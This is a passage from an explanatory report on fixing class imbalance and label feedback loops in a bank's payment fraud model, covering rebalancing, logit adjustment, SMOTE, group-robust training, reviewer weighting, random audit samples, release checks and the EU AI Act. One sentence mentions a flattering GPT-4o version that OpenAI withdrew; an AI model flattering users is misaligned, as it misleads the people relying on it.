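Rebalancing also worsened the models' calibration, making them overestimate risk. When a rebalanced model estimated a patient's risk of cancer at 50%, the true risk was roughly 20%. In simulations where only 1% of patients had the condition, an estimate of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 1%. A doctor who used these estimates to refer every patient above a fixed risk would refer far too many. At cut-offs of 30% or more, using the rebalanced tumour models was worse than referring nobody.

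The size of the error is easy to predict. Training on equal numbers removes the prior odds from Bayes' rule, which raises every log-odds score by about

ln((1 − π) / π)

where π is the true prevalence. That is 4.6 at a prevalence of 1% and 6.9 for class B. A payment with a true 1% chance of being class B would get a score of 91%. If the bank kept its 1% cut-off, it would flag every payment with a true chance above about 1 in 100,000.

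Developers can correct the inflated scores by shifting them back down. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, the average overestimate almost disappeared. But they point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, and in their tests it never did. Undersampling often made the ranking worse because it threw away data. With 2,500 patients and a 1% prevalence, it left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients to train on.

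They tested only logistic regression and only prevalences of 1% or higher. Results for other models are less consistent. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a study in which resampling appeared to improve the ranking for some machine-learning methods, though the resulting models often predicted too many events. For the bank, a sensible default is to train on the true proportions and move the cut-off, and to rebalance only if this improves the ranking in a test.

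Reweighting may also have less effect than developers expect in a large neural network. If the network fits every training example perfectly, the loss on each is zero and stays zero even when multiplied by 1,000.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects for class frequency directly. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a class before converting its scores to probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the class y with the highest value of

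f_y(x) − τ × ln π_y

where f_y(x) is the logit for event x, π_y is the class prior (its share of the training data), and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, the result for one payment might look like this:

| | Harmless | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior π | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Model's probability | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Logit (ln of the probability) | −0.05 | −3.51 | −3.91 |
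| Correction (−ln π) | +0.02 | +3.96 | +6.91 |
| Adjusted score | −0.03 | 0.46 | 3.00 |

The unadjusted model would label this payment harmless. The adjusted model labels it class B, because the payment's 2% chance of belonging to that class is 20 times the class's usual rate.

Developers can apply the correction to a finished model, which costs almost nothing, or build it into the training loss by adding τ × ln π_y to each logit. Doing both would correct twice. Menon and colleagues tested each version on four sets of photographs with many rare classes. They measured the balanced error, which averages the error rates of all classes and gives each class the same weight:

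| Dataset | No correction | Correction after training | Correction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

These are useful gains for one line of code, but most of the error remains. The correction changes how the model uses its existing evidence but adds none about the rare classes.

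The balanced error is also the wrong target for the bank. It treats one missed B event as equal to 980 false alarms, because there are 980 harmless payments for every B event. A miss costs the bank $990 and a false alarm costs $10, so the right ratio is 99. In the earlier case where 80 B events match 15,920 harmless ones on every recorded fact, logit adjustment with τ = 1 would flag all 16,000. The bank would spend $159,200 on false alarms to prevent at most $79,200 in fraud. An offset of ln 99, or about 4.6, between class B and harmless events would match the bank's costs and flag none of those payments.

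The method also assumes that the model's scores are calibrated. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses this, because subtracting ln π from a distorted score gives another distorted score. Menon and colleagues suggest tuning τ for this reason. The method further assumes that a class looks the same in training as in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains how this assumption fails when developers retrain all of a large model's parameters. The training examples of a rare class end up close together in the model's internal representation, but new examples remain scattered. An offset also can't correct for fraud methods that the training examples didn't include.

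#### Simple methods against complex ones

Researchers have proposed many remedies that are more elaborate, and some add little. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequency in the correction with the model's own average prediction for that class. This raised the accuracy of ten already trained models by 0.2 to 1.3 points. With this correction, a 2020 method that retrains only a model's final layer reached 72.6% on iNaturalist, while three more complex methods from 2021 and 2022 reached 70.3% to 72.0%.

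On ImageNet-LT, however, the simple method reached only 50.1%, while the best newer ones exceeded 57%. Developers should therefore start with a correction after training, which they can test in an afternoon, and adopt a complex method only if it beats that baseline on their own data. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) warns that even improved versions of reweighting and logit adjustment can overfit rare classes, so developers should compare the methods on new cases of each class.

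### Synthetic examples

SMOTE, a widely used method, invents rare cases by interpolation. For each real case x, it finds the nearest cases of the same class (usually five), picks one of them, x′, and creates

x_new = x + u × (x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If two B payments were for $200 and $400 and u is 0.25, the invented payment is for $250.

Every case SMOTE creates lies between cases that the bank already has. It can fill gaps within a known fraud method but can't produce an unknown one, and a point halfway between two different methods may describe a payment that no fraudster would make. In tests by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, SMOTE didn't improve the ranking, and it made the probabilities both too high and too extreme. The heart surgery paper cites a more favourable result, in which a mix of oversampling methods that preserved the variety of the cases improved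 the detection of rare deaths.

### Training for the worst-off group

GroupDRO, a method for models with known groups, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average:

minimise max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. This puts class B at the centre of training, but at any price to the rest. Measured by miss rates, a model that misses 70% of B and 15% of A would count as better than one that misses 80% and 5%, although it catches only 10 more B events and loses 190 A events. If class B is inherently hard, the model can sacrifice a lot of accuracy elsewhere for very little.

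GroupDRO also requires group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training a model, collecting the examples it gets wrong, and retraining with more weight on those. In the running example, the model's errors include 3,175 false alarms and 175 misses, so class B would make up only 2.4% of the examples that gain weight. With the bank's faulty log, class B would gain almost no weight, because a missed B event labelled "harmless" doesn't count as an error.

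Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which needs less computation, retrains only a network's last layer, on data in which every group is equally common. Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, adapted JTT and DFR to models that first learn by filling in missing fields in a table. The DFR version did better than the JTT version on a bank's marketing records and on census data, with AUCs 14% and 25% higher, respectively, than ordinary training. These figures measure overall performance, so they don't establish how much the worst-off groups gained.

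### A separate cut-off for each class

The bank can also give class B its own score, with a cut-off based on the cost formula given earlier. A single score for "harmful" is inadequate because it mostly measures resemblance to class A. Separate scoring leaves the probabilities intact and keeps the trade-off visible, so it is preferable to rebalancing when both catch the same cases.

It takes reviewers' time. If the bank flags the 300 payments with the B pattern described earlier and can't hire more reviewers, those payments displace the 300 lowest-scoring flags from the queue. The bank should then compare the expected losses in the two sets.

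### Recording a judgement before the model's

The review process also needs repair, because reviewers dismiss half the B events they see. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) proposes a system that records a person's decision and her confidence in it before showing any advice. It then records whether she accepts advice that contradicts her.

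If a reviewer first judges a payment harmless, then sees a score of 90% and confirms the flag, a log of final decisions would show only a human confirmation. The extra record of the first judgment shows that the label came from the model, so developers who train on that label would be feeding the model its own output. If the extra step adds a tenth to the time per flag, it costs the bank $5,000 a month.

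The first judgement is only partly independent, as the face-judging experiments showed. Reviewers whose queue contains only flagged payments also know that the model flagged each case before they open it. The bank can weaken that cue by mixing in randomly drawn payments and hiding which are which.

Wolczynski and colleagues go further, with an algorithm that estimates the chance that a person will accept a piece of advice and withholds it if that chance is below 50%. Contradicting people takes up their time, and too many contradictions can lead them to ignore the system. In tests with simulated people, the algorithm produced better results than similar rule-based systems. This rule could backfire for a blind spot, because people tend to reject advice when they are confident, and confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. If a reviewer is confidently wrong about class B, the system would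 withhold its warnings from her on those payments.

### Asking for reasons

When people give a reason for overriding a recommendation, it can be easier to tell apart overrides that call for opposite responses. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than recommended because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold. They may have chosen larger boxes for other orders to save effort. The company should learn only from the smaller boxes, but both appear in a log simply as overrides. When the researchers adjusted the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to overrule, overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

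Some reasons for overrides are unrelated to the case. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They overrode the usual rule in favour of a type of housing more often when places there had just become free. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, and staffing schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Even so, a developer who treated every override as a judgement about the household would misread those that partly reflected how many beds were free.

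In the theoretical model by Pokharel and colleagues, a caseworker has a limited number of overrides and uses one only if the benefit exceeds the value of saving it for later, so they may accept recommendations they disagree with. A bank that discourages frequent overrides should expect its reviewers to do the same, and should record the queue length and any limit on overrides next to the reviewer's reason.

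### Weighting reviewers by accuracy

When reviewers disagree, the bank can give more weight to the accurate ones. If a reviewer is right with probability p on harmful and harmless events alike, and the reviewers decide independently, the best weight for her vote is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. If the better reviewer calls a payment harmful and two weaker ones call it harmless, her vote outweighs theirs. Assuming the payment was equally likely beforehand to be harmful or harmless, the odds that she is right are 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1. A simple majority would be wrong in four out of five such cases.

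However, weighting reviewers by accuracy can reduce the influence of a minority that is correct. Suppose two reviewers each catch 95% of class A and 10% of class B, and a third catches 80% of A and 90% of B. Nearly all the harmful events in the queue are class A, so the first two score 94% overall and the third scores 80%. The third reviewer gets the lowest weight, and the other two outvote her on class B, which she recognises far more often than they do. The problem is worse if the bank measures accuracy by agreement with the majority, because most of the B events she catches then count as mistakes.

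Weights can avoid this if the bank measures accuracy separately for each class and against confirmed outcomes. Let each reviewer wrongly confirm 5% of harmless events, and consider flags that only the third reviewer calls harmful:

| Event | In the queue | Chance of this vote | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1,805 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Class B | 20 | 72.9% | 15 |
| Harmless | 3,175 | 4.5% | 143 |

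The minority vote is usually wrong here, but about 9% of these flags are class B, far above the bank's 1% threshold. Sending all 162 to a specialist at $10 each would cost $1,620 and could prevent over $14,000 in fraud, so the minority vote is worth keeping.

This reply holds in principle, but each reviewer sees so few real B events that the bank would need planted cases to measure her accuracy on them. Reading every flag three times would also cost an extra $100,000 a month, slightly more than all class B fraud. It would be cheaper to have several people read only a sample of the flags and to send disagreements to a specialist instead of settling them by vote.

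A field experiment with merchants, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, supports measuring accuracy by type of case. The merchants overrode 71% of an algorithm's recommendations, and profitability fell by 5.8%. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were growing, for which the algorithm had little history, but hurt with declining products. A single accuracy score for each merchant would have averaged these effects.

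### Routing cases to people or to the model

A routing system makes some decisions alone and passes others to a person, whereas reviewers in the running example make the final decision on every flag. Routing saves time when people and the model are good at different things.

Expected skill enters through the cost calculation. If a reviewer catches a share h of the harmful events she sees, sending her a payment pays off when

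p × h × $990 > $10

where p is the chance that the payment is harmful. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 1%. For class B, reviewers catch only half, so it rises to 2%. The router would then send people fewer payments of the kind that they handle badly, although the model handles those badly too. When neither is good at a class, the bank needs better reviewers for it, such as a specialist team.

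Routing also brings back the selective labels problem, because the cases the model decides alone get no human label. The bank would have to keep sending a random sample of them to people to correct the router's estimate of the model's skill.

### A random quota and inverse-probability weights

The basic way to repair the loop is to make the audit sample permanent, by reviewing a fixed number of randomly chosen events each month, and to train the model on the results.

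Developers then weight each reviewed event by one over its probability of selection. Flagged events count once because people review all of them, while a case found in a 1% sample of unflagged events counts 100 times because it represents about 100 such cases. Developers leave unreviewed events out of the training set, which stops false "harmless" labels from accumulating.

The weighted estimates are right on average, but for a rare class they vary enormously. If N missed events each have a probability ψ of entering the sample, the standard error of their estimated number is

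√(N × (1 − ψ) / ψ)

For the 80 missed B events this gives:

| Unflagged events reviewed | Monthly cost | Chance of finding no B event | Standard error (true number 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,500 | 45% | 89 |
| 5% | $47,500 | 2% | 39 |
| 20% | $190,000 | almost none | 18 |
| 1%, averaged over a year | $9,500 | almost none over the year | 26 |

A 1% sample works well for class A, whose estimated total of 1,900 has a standard error of 97. Averaging over a year is the easiest way to steady the estimate for class B, but sudden changes will take longer to detect.

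The same problem affects training. One B event with a weight of 100 influences the model as much as 100 identical copies would, so the model may memorise that single payment. Developers often cap the weights to limit this effect. A cap of 20 reduces the standard error from 89 to 18, but it also lowers the average estimate from 80 to 16. The typical error falls to about 66, but the estimate is now almost always too low. Because the bank already undercounts this class, pooling several months of samples is safer than capping the weights.

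### A steady supply of human labels

A random quota also guarantees some new human labels in every round. There is no agreed minimum share for this quota. Labellers still need the balanced feedback and recalibration described earlier.

Corrections may help much more with false alarms than with misses, according to a factory inspection experiment in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026). The detector stores features of normal products and flags an image if any part of it looks too different from them. When an operator marks a flagged image as normal, the system adds the image's features to the store. When an operator marks a missed defect, the system removes the stored features closest to the defect.

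With ten verified images per product as a starting point, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained detector. They significantly improved detection in 12 of 15 product categories and harmed it in none. However, the entire gain came from correcting false alarms, and correcting missed defects had almost no effect. A bank whose reviewers only dismiss false alarms could therefore see its model improve every month without catching any more of class B.

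Choosing images at random worked as well as choosing those the detector was least certain about. But the simulated operator saw only images that the system had already got wrong, and the review period was long enough to correct nearly all of them, so this result isn't evidence that random review finds rare misses. The operator also never made a mistake. Abbas and colleagues expect wrong labels to do the most harm when the store of normal images is small.

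### A test set that the system never touches

A repair can look successful when developers test it only on the cases they used to make it. In the factory experiment, scores on the reviewed images rose towards a perfect AUC of 1 because the detector had stored those images. On separate images, the basic form of correction either did not help or did some harm in six categories where the detector was already well trained.

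The bank's test set should be a separate audit sample. Developers should keep the classes in their true proportions, or weight the results accordingly, and never train on these events. Because B events are rare, drawing enough of them at random to measure the miss rate within 10 points would cost $620,000, as calculated earlier, and the model can't learn from any that are in the test set. Many operators will have to build the set up over several years or share confirmed cases with other institutions.

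### Checks for each class before a release

With such a test set, the bank can compare every new version with the current one, class by class, and block the release if performance on any class drops by more than a preset limit. OpenAI promised a similar rule for behaviour problems after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The first retraining in the earlier example could easily have passed a limit on the overall miss rate alone.

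Both versions should run on the same cases so that they can be compared on the ones where they disagree. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. For example, if the current version catches 12 of 62 B events and the new one catches only 1 of those 12 and no others, they disagree on 11 events, and the current version is right on all 11. If the versions were equally good, the chance of all 11 going against the new one would be 1 in 2,048, so the bank should block it.

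With ten B events, the current version would catch about two and the new one probably none. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that both disagreements favored the current one. Ten cases are enough to show that class B is a blind spot, as shown earlier, but too few to show that a release has made it worse. Until the bank has more cases, it should investigate any B event that the new version misses and the current one catches, and keep the current version ready to restore.

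### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these repairs a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination.
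- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to override its output and to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

These articles don't set a maximum miss rate or require a random quota or a check for each event class. The Act also exempts financial fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the bank in the running example probably wouldn't have these duties for its payment filter.

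The duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements until their design changes significantly. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it leaves open whether retraining a model every month would end the exemption.

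The amendment also added Article 4a, which allows the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The Act already allowed this for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems, and it mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. It doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the article must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must not pass the sensitive data to others.

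They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias. If a system retrains regularly, a corrected gap can return in the next version, and a company that has deleted its group labels will have no direct way to notice it.
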